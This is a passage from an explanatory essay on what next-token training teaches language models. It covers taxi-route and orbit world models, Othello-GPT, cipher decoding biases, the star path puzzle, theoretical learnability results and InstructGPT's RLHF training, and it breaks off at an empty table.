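The researchers found a distinct activation pattern for almost every intersection. To check that the network uses these patterns, they chose two intersections on different sides of the same destination. While the taxi was at one intersection, they replaced that intersection's pattern with the other's. The network then usually chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection, doing so in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections. Separate probes, given an intersection and a turn, identified the next intersection correctly 89% of the time. The network also encodes the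 direction of the destination in what the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

The errors arise because the network packs more than 4,500 intersection patterns into a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, an overlapping pattern can become stronger, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the positions in training but 5.4% in a test based on the map-drawing experiment. The damage is limited because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so mistaking one for another often still produces a legal turn.

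Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the compression test. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that had failed the test, and found that the network had located both taxis at the correct shared intersection in every pair. The failures came later, as the continuations led into unfamiliar situations.

This is a good answer to the claim that the network trained on random routes has no coherent map, but it is more limited than it may seem. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position signal, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on a severe detour test only from 63% to 72%. For the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read just 12.7% of intersections. The earlier probe's figure was 91%, but that was an average over positions, which gives busy intersections more weight, and the two studies read the activations differently.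 The original conclusion therefore still looks right for the networks trained on routes that resembled sensible driving.

The network's shape matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi task and found that adding layers helped substantially, while widening them helped very little. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a narrower network with the same number of layers scored 77.5% on the detour test with plain next-token prediction.

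### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that can predict orbits has made the same step. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r:

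F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

G is a constant. The test had five steps.

1. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It did so almost perfectly on new solar systems, and its predictions were still good 100 steps ahead.
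3. They fine-tuned this network to output forces instead of positions, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system. A network that already represented the relevant quantities should need few examples. Its forces for the remaining points were poor.
4. They fine-tuned it again on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)).
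5. As a control, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no predictor could learn that mass from the orbit. The test largely allows for this limit. In the third step, the researchers scaled the forces within each system so that only distance and direction mattered. In the fourth, they supplied two true values for each test system. The network's input also included the planet's coordinates, from which it could in principle have calculated the distance.

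Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also made mostly poor predictions of the force, even though their training text covers Newton's law. The researchers gave them the orbits of five planets, with the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, and asked for the missing values. The prompt described the planet and the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces, so the test partly measured whether the models would recognise what the numbers represented.

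### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame some of the failure on the way the earlier study turned positions into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501. The researchers examined the original network's embeddings and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

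They therefore trained new transformers on raw coordinates, adding a little noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than the ones that used tokens. But when they could see 100 past positions, their activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and still did not represent force precisely, as if the networks had fitted Kepler's ellipse to the past positions and extended it.

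Force appeared when the researchers let the network see only two positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law lets us calculate the next position from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, so the natural way to continue the orbit from two positions is to calculate the acceleration, which depends on the direction of the sun and the distance to it. A linear probe could read the force almost exactly from the network that saw only two positions (R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit), compared with about 0.9 for the network that saw 100. The dimensions of the ellipse could be read more accurately from the network that saw 100 positions.

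The network with the longer context also predicted future positions more accurately, because an estimate based on many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on next-step prediction therefore did not favor Newton's account. An ellipse is also a true description of the orbit, and the better one for this task, although Liu and colleagues regard the Kepler-like network as a curve-fitter without real understanding. Their simplified data used the same solar mass for every system, so two positions are enough to predict the next one. Their evidence that a network learned Newton's law also comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the network would pass the earlier study's test on new tasks.

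### What prediction rewards

The results fit together once we ask what a predictor needs to tell apart. Suppose two histories, h and h′, give every continuation the same probability:

P(continuation | h) = P(continuation | h′)

If two histories have the same distribution of continuations, a predictor can treat them as the same without increasing its loss, even if the situations that produced them differ. For example, a planet's mass doesn't affect its orbit, so a model can predict the orbit without knowing the mass. If the continuations differ, confusing the histories increases the loss, though the increase can be small. In an Othello position with nine equally likely legal moves, a network that has one square wrong might count ten. If it gives each of the ten the same probability, its loss rises by log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits. If the wrong square doesn't change the set of legal moves,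 the loss on this turn stays the same. The square may matter on the next turn, but the network will still have the full list of moves played so far.

Vafa and colleagues prove in their taxi study that if a model distinguishes legal from illegal next tokens after every possible history, it must also accept exactly the right set of longer sequences. But a model can be nearly right about next tokens without being nearly right about the source, as the game with seven columns shows.

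The penalty for confusing histories also explains why a network learns so much about structure from random data. A taxi that always follows the shortest route never visits most combinations of position and destination, so training hardly penalises a network for confusing them. Random routes and random games cover far more of the possibilities. Most human text is more like the shortest routes, because people seldom write down what would happen if someone did something pointless.

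Vafa and colleagues' orbit paper contains direct evidence that networks may learn only part of the state behind their data. When the researchers fine-tuned an Othello network of a type called Mamba to write out the board, many of its boards had mistakes, but the legal moves on these faulty boards often matched those on the true ones. In the paper's words, the network was recovering "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. The other kinds of network they tested, including transformers, also tended to treat two different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. The taxi network likewise had similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns.

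Other researchers describe Othello-GPT as a collection of local rules. Vafa and colleagues support their reading by citing a 2024 analysis that Karvonen co-wrote, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. A local rule might be "if this square is empty, the next one is yours and the one beyond it is mine, then this square is legal". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, branching sets of yes-or-no questions, to look for such rules in individual neurons.

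The local rules are compatible with an internal board, though people sometimes present them as a refutation of it. The example rule refers to the contents of squares, so a network that applies it needs some representation of those contents. The 2025 work on neurons describes the network as first updating a representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. The local rules are evidence against a compact, general procedure, such as a single routine that checks any line in any direction. A programmer would write that routine once, but the network may have learned many versions of it for different parts of the board.

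Whether training is narrow or general depends mostly on whether the partial state is useful for anything else. Vafa and colleagues tested this in two ways, with rather different results. In the first test, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. A network that recognises boards should give the same answer for two orders of play that lead to the same position. The transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708, so pretraining had not helped.

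In the second, they fine-tuned the transformers to answer simple questions about the position:

| Question | Accuracy without pretraining | Accuracy after next-token pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to continue games had made it much easier for these networks to later learn to count discs. The random labels depend on the exact board, so one wrong square can change the answer, while a count is usually right even if a few squares are wrong. The transformer had learned more than a list of likely moves, but this knowledge transferred well only to tasks that don't require every square to be right.

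## Ciphers and a path-finding puzzle: where next-token training falls short

Decoding a message requires getting every letter right, unlike counting the discs on an Othello board, where a few wrong squares are tolerable. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used ciphers to test a prediction about where language models should fail. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Biologists explain why people's backs often ache by pointing out that the human back evolved for life on four legs. The researchers argue similarly that because pretraining shapes a language model to predict internet text, the model should show traces of that origin when people use it for something else.

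### The pull of likely text

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and starts again at "a" after "z". To decode a message by hand, number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25, subtract the shift from each letter's number, and add 26 if the result is below zero. With a shift of 13, which internet users call rot-13, the word "pbqr" decodes like this:

| Cipher letter | Its number | Minus 13 | Plain letter |
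|---|---|---|---|
| p | 15 | 2 | c |
| b | 1 | −12, so 14 | o |
| q | 16 | 3 | d |
| r | 17 | 4 | e |

The answer is "code", no matter how common that word is in English. A person who can decode a message with a shift of 13 can also decode one with a shift of 12.

A language model is trained to find probable continuations, and Bayes' rule shows why this could cause trouble:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

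P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. P(input | output) measures how well a candidate fits the cipher text. P(output) is how probable the candidate is as text on its own. For an exact decoder, only one candidate fits, so P(output) makes no difference. But a trained network seldom rules out the wrong candidates completely, so P(output) can affect which one it picks.

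Suppose the message is either "Well, if they don't come, so be it" or the same sentence with "code" in place of "come". In rot-13, the two words are "pbzr" and "pbqr". Assume that "come" is 1,000 times as likely as "code" in this sentence, and that the model decodes slightly imprecisely, so that P(input | output) is 0.9 for the right word and 0.01 for the other.

| Cipher word | Weight of "come" | Weight of "code" | Model's answer |
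|---|---|---|---|
| pbzr | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | come (right) |
| pbqr | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | come (wrong) |

The imprecision is harmless when the right answer is likely, but when the right answer is unlikely, the model gives the wrong word a probability of about 92%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on prediction should behave much as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that models actually do.

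*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses similar reasoning to isolate P(output). It gives small open models random strings of letters and treats the 26 possible shifts as candidate answers. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any stable preference for one shift must come from the model.

### What GPT-4 could decode

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, starting with 100 sentences from a news site (such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). They made a less likely version of each by replacing some words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and a very unlikely one by shuffling the words of that version ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 without a mistake, but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

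That gap alone doesn't show that the model erred by favoring likely text, since shuffled sentences might be harder for some other reason. A second experiment is more convincing because it tests a prediction about which mistakes the models will make. The researchers replaced one word in each sentence with a similar word that made little sense there. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 changed a plan to collaborate with "otters" to one with "others", and a bridge of their "owl" to one of their "own". The same tendency is useful when a user makes a typing error.

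Other tasks with one right answer showed the same pattern. GPT-4 put the words of a reversed sentence back in order 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, it succeeded 83% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 2% when it was a jumble.

The choice of cipher mattered even more. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. Those three shifts are the most common in a large collection of web text. Writers use 1 as the simplest example, 3 because Julius Caesar used it, and 13 to hide spoilers on forums. GPT-4's accuracy didn't match frequency exactly, since it did better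 with 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in that collection. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

With a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers often had nothing to do with the message. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question". We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because when a model can hardly read the cipher text, its answer depends almost entirely on P(output), which is high for famous quotations.

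Sorting provided a control. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways (82% and 80%). So reversing an order isn't in itself especially hard for the model.

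The penalty for rare tasks probably reflects the training data more than the objective. A network usually does worse on tasks that were less common in its training, whatever its loss function, and researchers found a similar pattern when open models multiplied rare numbers. The bias towards likely answers is easier to trace to next-token prediction, which trains a model to estimate what text is probable. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for answers without written reasoning. They accept that better prompts would raise the scores, since they claim only that some cases are harder than others.

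### How far the effects have shrunk

Writing out the steps helps with rare ciphers. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words. Given an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letter-by-letter mapping before giving its decoded text.

| Shift | English words decoded correctly | Nonsense words decoded correctly |
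|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

GPT-4o still did better with Caesar's shift of 3 than with the other shifts on English words, but not on nonsense. With every shift, it did much better on English than on nonsense. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised the encoded forms of common words. That could explain its perfect score with a shift of 3, but it is less convincing for a shift of 9, which people seldom use. A tendency to output real words would help with all three shifts.

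They also asked GPT-4o to write a full table of letter substitutions before its answer. Every usable table they checked was correct, but GPT-4o still failed to apply the substitutions reliably. Across encoding and decoding, only 10% of its final texts were completely right for English words with a shift of 6, and 2% with a shift of 9.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its accuracy on the rot-13 task ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them, 45 percentage points, is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38.

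The penalty for rare tasks shrank much more. GPT-4 had formed words from the first letters of a list 76% of the time and from the second letters only 3%, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. o1-preview also decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12. With less likely sentences, it again did better on the more common shift of 13. It used far more tokens on the rare versions of both tasks, even where its accuracy was the same, which suggests they were still harder for it.

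McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for what remains. The model generates its reasoning as text too, so each step may be biased towards probable wording. If it compares several lines of reasoning, it may also tend to choose one that ends in a plausible answer.

In April 2026, Sweigart (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*) gave newer chatbots a rot-13 message asking them to call him Christopher. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all did, while a safety filter stopped the chat with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The test used one natural English message in the most common cipher, and o1-preview would probably have succeeded on it too. The result therefore doesn't show whether rare ciphers or unlikely answers still cause problems.

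*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about newer models. It tested table reading by changing facts in databases and asking the same questions before and after. GPT-5.4-Mini was just as accurate after the change when the answer was in a single cell. Accuracy dropped much more when a question required combining tables or a longer chain of reasoning, and this gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear. As with decoding shuffled sentences, the correct answer was one the model had less reason to expect, though the tasks differ. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models perform better when a prompt uses more common wording. Its theorems establish only that common wording has a lower loss, and it presents the link to better answers as a hypothesis supported by experiments.

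By late 2024, models did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones in easy cases, but unlikely answers were still much harder for them to produce than likely ones. A model that can write and run a short program can avoid both problems, because the program applies the same subtraction to every letter. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding a component of this kind because it doesn't rely on probability.

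### A star with five arms

More practice should help with a rare cipher. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed a puzzle that networks fail even after training on 200,000 examples of it. A version with five arms looks like this:

```
          ┌── 12 ── 40 ── 77 ──  5
          ├── 58 ──  3 ── 21 ── 90
start 9 ──┼── 34 ── 66 ──  2 ── 15  goal
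          ├── 81 ── 27 ── 50 ── 63
          └──  6 ── 92 ── 48 ── 19
```

Instead of the drawing, the network receives the 20 connections (such as 66→2, 9→81, 3→21) in random order, followed by the start and the goal. It has to write the path 9, 34, 66, 2, 15. Every puzzle has the same shape but different numbers, so a network can't solve new ones from memory.

The puzzle is easy to solve by working backward from the goal, 15. Only one connection ends at 15, and it comes from 2. Only one ends at 2, and it comes from 66. Going back once more gives 34, so the path must start with 34.

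Teacher forcing gives the network little reason to learn this method. During training, it predicts each step after seeing the true earlier steps:

| True path so far | Next step | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34 | Working out which of the five arms leads to 15 |
| 9, 34 | 66 | Finding the connection that starts at 34 |
| 9, 34, 66 | 2 | Finding the connection that starts at 66 |
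| 9, 34, 66, 2 | 15 | Finding the connection that starts at 2 |

For the last three steps, the network only has to look up the latest number and copy the one that follows it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this reliance on the revealed part of the answer the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements.

Once the network has learned to copy, those three steps have almost no loss left, so it learns nothing more from them. It can now learn to look ahead only from the first step. To choose 34 there, it must do three backward lookups in a row, and training provides a signal only about the end result. If the network could try ten different operations for each lookup, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Only one of them reliably gives 34, and a combination with two correct operations out of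 three does no better than a guess. If the network still had to learn the later steps by working backwards, it could learn one lookup at a time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different type of network. All three eventually fitted the training puzzles perfectly, which means they had memorised the first steps. On new puzzles, they found the right path about as often as a network that picks an arm at random and follows it, which is about 20% of the time with five arms.

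The researchers confirmed the explanation by supplying a random first step, which was often on the wrong arm. In almost every case the networks followed that arm faithfully to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. (The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on.)

Such a network would look quite good by the usual measure of prediction, which supplies the true earlier steps. It predicts the first of the four steps correctly 20% of the time and the other three every time, for an average of 80%. Its only substantial loss on new puzzles would be about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), at the first step. But that step determines the rest of the path, so the network gets only 20% of complete paths right.

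### Reversed answers and several tokens at once

One fix is to train the network to write the path backwards, as 15, 2, 66, 34, 9. Each step then needs a single lookup, because only one connection ends at the current number. This improved performance greatly, and even networks trained from scratch solved the puzzle.

This result limits what the experiment shows about next-token prediction, because the reversed version changes only the order of the text. The objective is the same, and the model is still given the true earlier steps during training. Next-token training can therefore teach this method if the text presents the steps in a suitable order, though somebody has to know that order. It is obvious for the star puzzle, but there may be no such order for a novel or a research plan.

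The other fix removes the cue by replacing every revealed step with a meaningless marker, so the network must predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this teacherless training. Other researchers had proposed this way of predicting several tokens at once to make models generate faster.

It worked only some of the time. On most graphs, the task became so hard that the networks couldn't fit even the training puzzles. On some of the easier graphs, they also solved new puzzles, including the first step. Where the researchers tracked individual steps, the network learned the later ones sooner. It seemed to have learned on its own to work backwards from the goal.

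*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the puzzle as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. It acknowledges that teacherless training did not work consistently but treats its partial success as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. That interpretation seems right for this puzzle, but success on a few easy graphs is weak evidence that multi-token prediction could replace next-token prediction in general.

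It is also unclear how often ordinary text resembles the star puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest fiction as an example, because a writer may need to decide on a character's backstory before writing the conflict that it later resolves. A model that sees the conflict and the backstory during training can predict the resolution from them without learning how the writer planned all three together. They expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived resolutions. This is a conjecture, which they say would be hard to test. Much other text states its plan early, in an outline or a summary, so a model can learn to produce the plan as ordinary text before carrying it out.

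### Whether errors accumulate

People often confuse the failure on the star puzzle with LeCun's objection that errors accumulate during generation. If a model has a probability ε of making a mistake at each token, the probability that all n tokens are right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, 100 tokens are all correct 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The figure falls to 13% for 200 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. If this calculation applied to ordinary writing, long answers would almost always contain an error.

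The formula assumes that exactly one sequence of tokens is right. That is true of a decoded message, but a question usually has many good answers, so an unexpected word isn't necessarily a mistake. The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that the model can't recover. If the model instead notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate falls to 0.1%, and 100 tokens end up correct about 90% of the time. The error rate can also start far below 1%, as it did for illegal moves in Carlini's chess games, although one early slip in tracking the board could have spoiled many later moves.

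There is still a real problem behind the formula, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as exposure bias, a side effect of teacher forcing. A model may handle its own mistakes badly because it has seen few of them in training, so one mistake can lead to more. The strength of this effect depends on the model and the task, and we can't calculate it from the formula.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main objection to LeCun's argument is that it assumes the model predicts each next token well. Such a model may have learned a good plan and only make mistakes while carrying it out, so a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct them. But on the star puzzle, the network never learned how to choose the first step. It makes its one mistake there and copies the rest perfectly.

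They add that no such checking program could recover a plan from a model that hasn't learned one. This is true, but checking could still find the right answer on a puzzle this small. If the model guessed randomly among five arms, a program that rejected each wrong path and asked the model for another would succeed after five attempts on average. But a task with ten such choices that could only be checked at the end would take nearly 10 million attempts on average (5¹⁰).

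### What a next-token predictor can learn in principle

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which a next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. Even a linear predictor is enough, which scores each possible next token by taking a weighted sum over the earlier tokens and then picks the highest. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of the objective, and it seems at first to contradict the star puzzle.

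This is surprising because linear predictors are normally very limited. They can't calculate "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. If a and b can each push a weighted sum above the threshold for answering 1, both together push it higher still, even though the correct answer is then 0.

An extra token solves the problem. Let the predictor first write c, which is 1 only if a + b is above 1.5. It can then use c as an input and answer 1 if a + b − 2c is above 0.5:

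| a | b | Extra token c | a + b − 2c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each step is a weighted sum with a threshold, but together the steps calculate something that no single weighted sum can. A longer calculation needs more intermediate tokens. If the training text includes all of them, the predictor only has to learn one simple step at a time.

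The theorem therefore depends on the data containing the intermediate steps. Malach notes that nobody can efficiently learn every computable function from its inputs and final outputs alone, and that supplying long records of the internal calculation is often impractical. He calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its length complexity, and shows that using a more powerful predictor can sometimes reduce that number.

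Malach's experiments fit the theory. A network with 775 million weights and no attention layers (the parts that let a transformer relate one token to another) learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked calculations. GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger, got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Malach trained his network specifically to multiply, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests how much written steps can help.

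The star puzzle is compatible with this theorem because its training answers leave out intermediate results the network needs. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that choosing the first step depends on the reversed path, which doesn't appear before it in the text. If each answer gave the reversed path first, every token would follow from a single lookup. Teacher forcing would then help, because the revealed tokens would be those intermediate results. The theorem shows what a suitable dataset could teach, but it doesn't show that the web is such a dataset. People often publish a result without the calculations, failed attempts and drafts behind it.

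In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) instead ask whether a model trained to predict one token at a time can still produce longer passages that resemble its training text. They define resemblance using a checker, called a distinguisher, which receives a passage from a real document followed by k more tokens from either the same document or the model. The checker might look for ungrammatical sentences or calculation mistakes. Its advantage, α, is the average difference between how often it flags the model's tokens and how often it flags the real ones.

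They prove that if the model has the lowest possible next-token loss for its size, and a slightly larger one would be hardly any better, no checker of limited size can have more than a small advantage. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a checker d outputs 1 for suspicious passages and 0 for others, and has an advantage of α.
2. Build a new model that makes suspicious passages less likely by multiplying the old model's probability for each k-token passage by e^(−α × d), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
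3. If these changes are made to suitable non-overlapping passages, the average loss falls by at least α²/4k per token.
4. A larger network can contain both the old model and the checker, so it could achieve this lower loss. If enlarging the network brings no such improvement, the checker can't exist.

The model can therefore be trained without reference to the checker, because anything a checker of this kind could detect can also be used to reduce the loss. The result counters part of the argument about accumulating errors, since the required model size doesn't depend on document length as long as the checker looks at only k tokens at a time.

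The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which ordinary training methods do not guarantee. The guaranteed improvement can also be extremely small. If a checker has an advantage of 0.1 on passages of ten tokens, α²/4k is 0.01/40 = 0.00025 nats, or about 0.0004 bits per token. Training that stopped slightly short of the minimum could leave such a flaw in place.

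Training on the star puzzle doesn't meet that assumption. A simple checker that follows a path to see whether it ends at the goal would accept every correct answer but reject about 80% of the answers from a network that guesses among five arms. Cao and Vempala's argument implies that a better predictor must exist, and the network that reads the puzzle backwards is one. Ordinary training didn't produce such a predictor. It reduced the loss to almost zero on the 200,000 training puzzles, but the theorem concerns the loss on the whole range of puzzles.

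The theorem also allows the model an enormous amount of computation. The network's size grows only polynomially in k, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially. Some heavy computation is hard to avoid, as Cao and Vempala illustrate with factoring, the example Yudkowsky also used. A checker can test proposed factors by multiplying them, but a model that satisfied every such checker would have to find the factors itself.

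## InstructGPT: what human feedback changed

Most requests to a chatbot have many right answers, unlike a cipher or a star puzzle, and a base model may continue the request instead of answering it. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 further so that it would follow such requests. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT and later used the same method, RLHF, on GPT-4.

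### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and selected them partly with a screening test. The contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first step, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the rest.

| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied | What training favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | A written answer | High probability for each token of that answer |
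| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers from models | Predicting which of two answers the person ranked higher |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing further | Answers with a high reward, less a penalty for moving away from the supervised model |

The first step uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but the loss was no longer a good guide to quality. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the training demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues continued for 16 passes because people preferred the answers produced after longer training. A model may get better at answering questions while becoming overconfident about particular wordings, which raises its loss.

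In the second step, a separate network with 6 billion weights learns to give each answer a single number, its reward. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. If r₁ is the reward of the answer that the person ranked higher in a pair and r₂ is the reward of the other, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the person does prefer it and 2.13 if they choose the other. The probability formula is the Elo formula from chess in a different unit, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Like Elo ratings, rewards have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted the scale to give the human demonstrations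 an average reward of 0.

So the reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts which of two answers a person will choose instead of the next token. It did this about as well as people did. Reward models matched the choices of the contractors whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6%. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

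In the third step, the language model writes an answer y to a prompt x and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts its weights to increase

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the supervised model that this step started from. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14 points. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that moves too far from the supervised model can produce answers that score well without being good. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

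The language model generated 256,000 answers in this step, about eight for each prompt. For the largest InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning of a model the same size took 0.13%.

### A small model that people preferred

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Changing GPT-3's prompt narrowed this gap without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's request that would make GPT-3 follow it. When GPT-3 used the better prompt, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

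The small InstructGPT had much less ability than the large GPT-3, but people preferred it because it applied that ability to answering them. With examples in the prompt, it scored 27.7 BLEU when translating French into English, while GPT-3 scored 39.9. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a description, it scored 55.9% and GPT-3 scored 79.1%.

InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text (21% of answers, compared with 41%). A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that the model had not merely learned the first group's taste, though this is a modest test because both groups came from the same agencies.

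The choice of prompts mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. Each of these models saw about 900,000 examples and still did slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. All three models were trained with the same loss, so the data accounts for the difference.

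More than 96% of the feedback data was in English, and very little of it involved code. Yet InstructGPT answered questions about programs and wrote the French story about the frog. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English and called the frog "the groda", using the Swedish word. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code roughly half the time.

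InstructGPT probably learned French and code in pretraining, and feedback on English taught it to treat a request as something to carry out. If so, it applied what it learned from that feedback even in languages where hardly anyone had demonstrated the behavior. The evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often it holds.

### Lost abilities and a dose of pretraining

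Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on several standard tests. The researchers called this an alignment tax and reduced it by also training the model on GPT-3's pretraining text with the original next-token loss, using eight pieces of text for each answer the model wrote. The scores below are for models with 175 billion weights, given examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
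|---|---|---|---|
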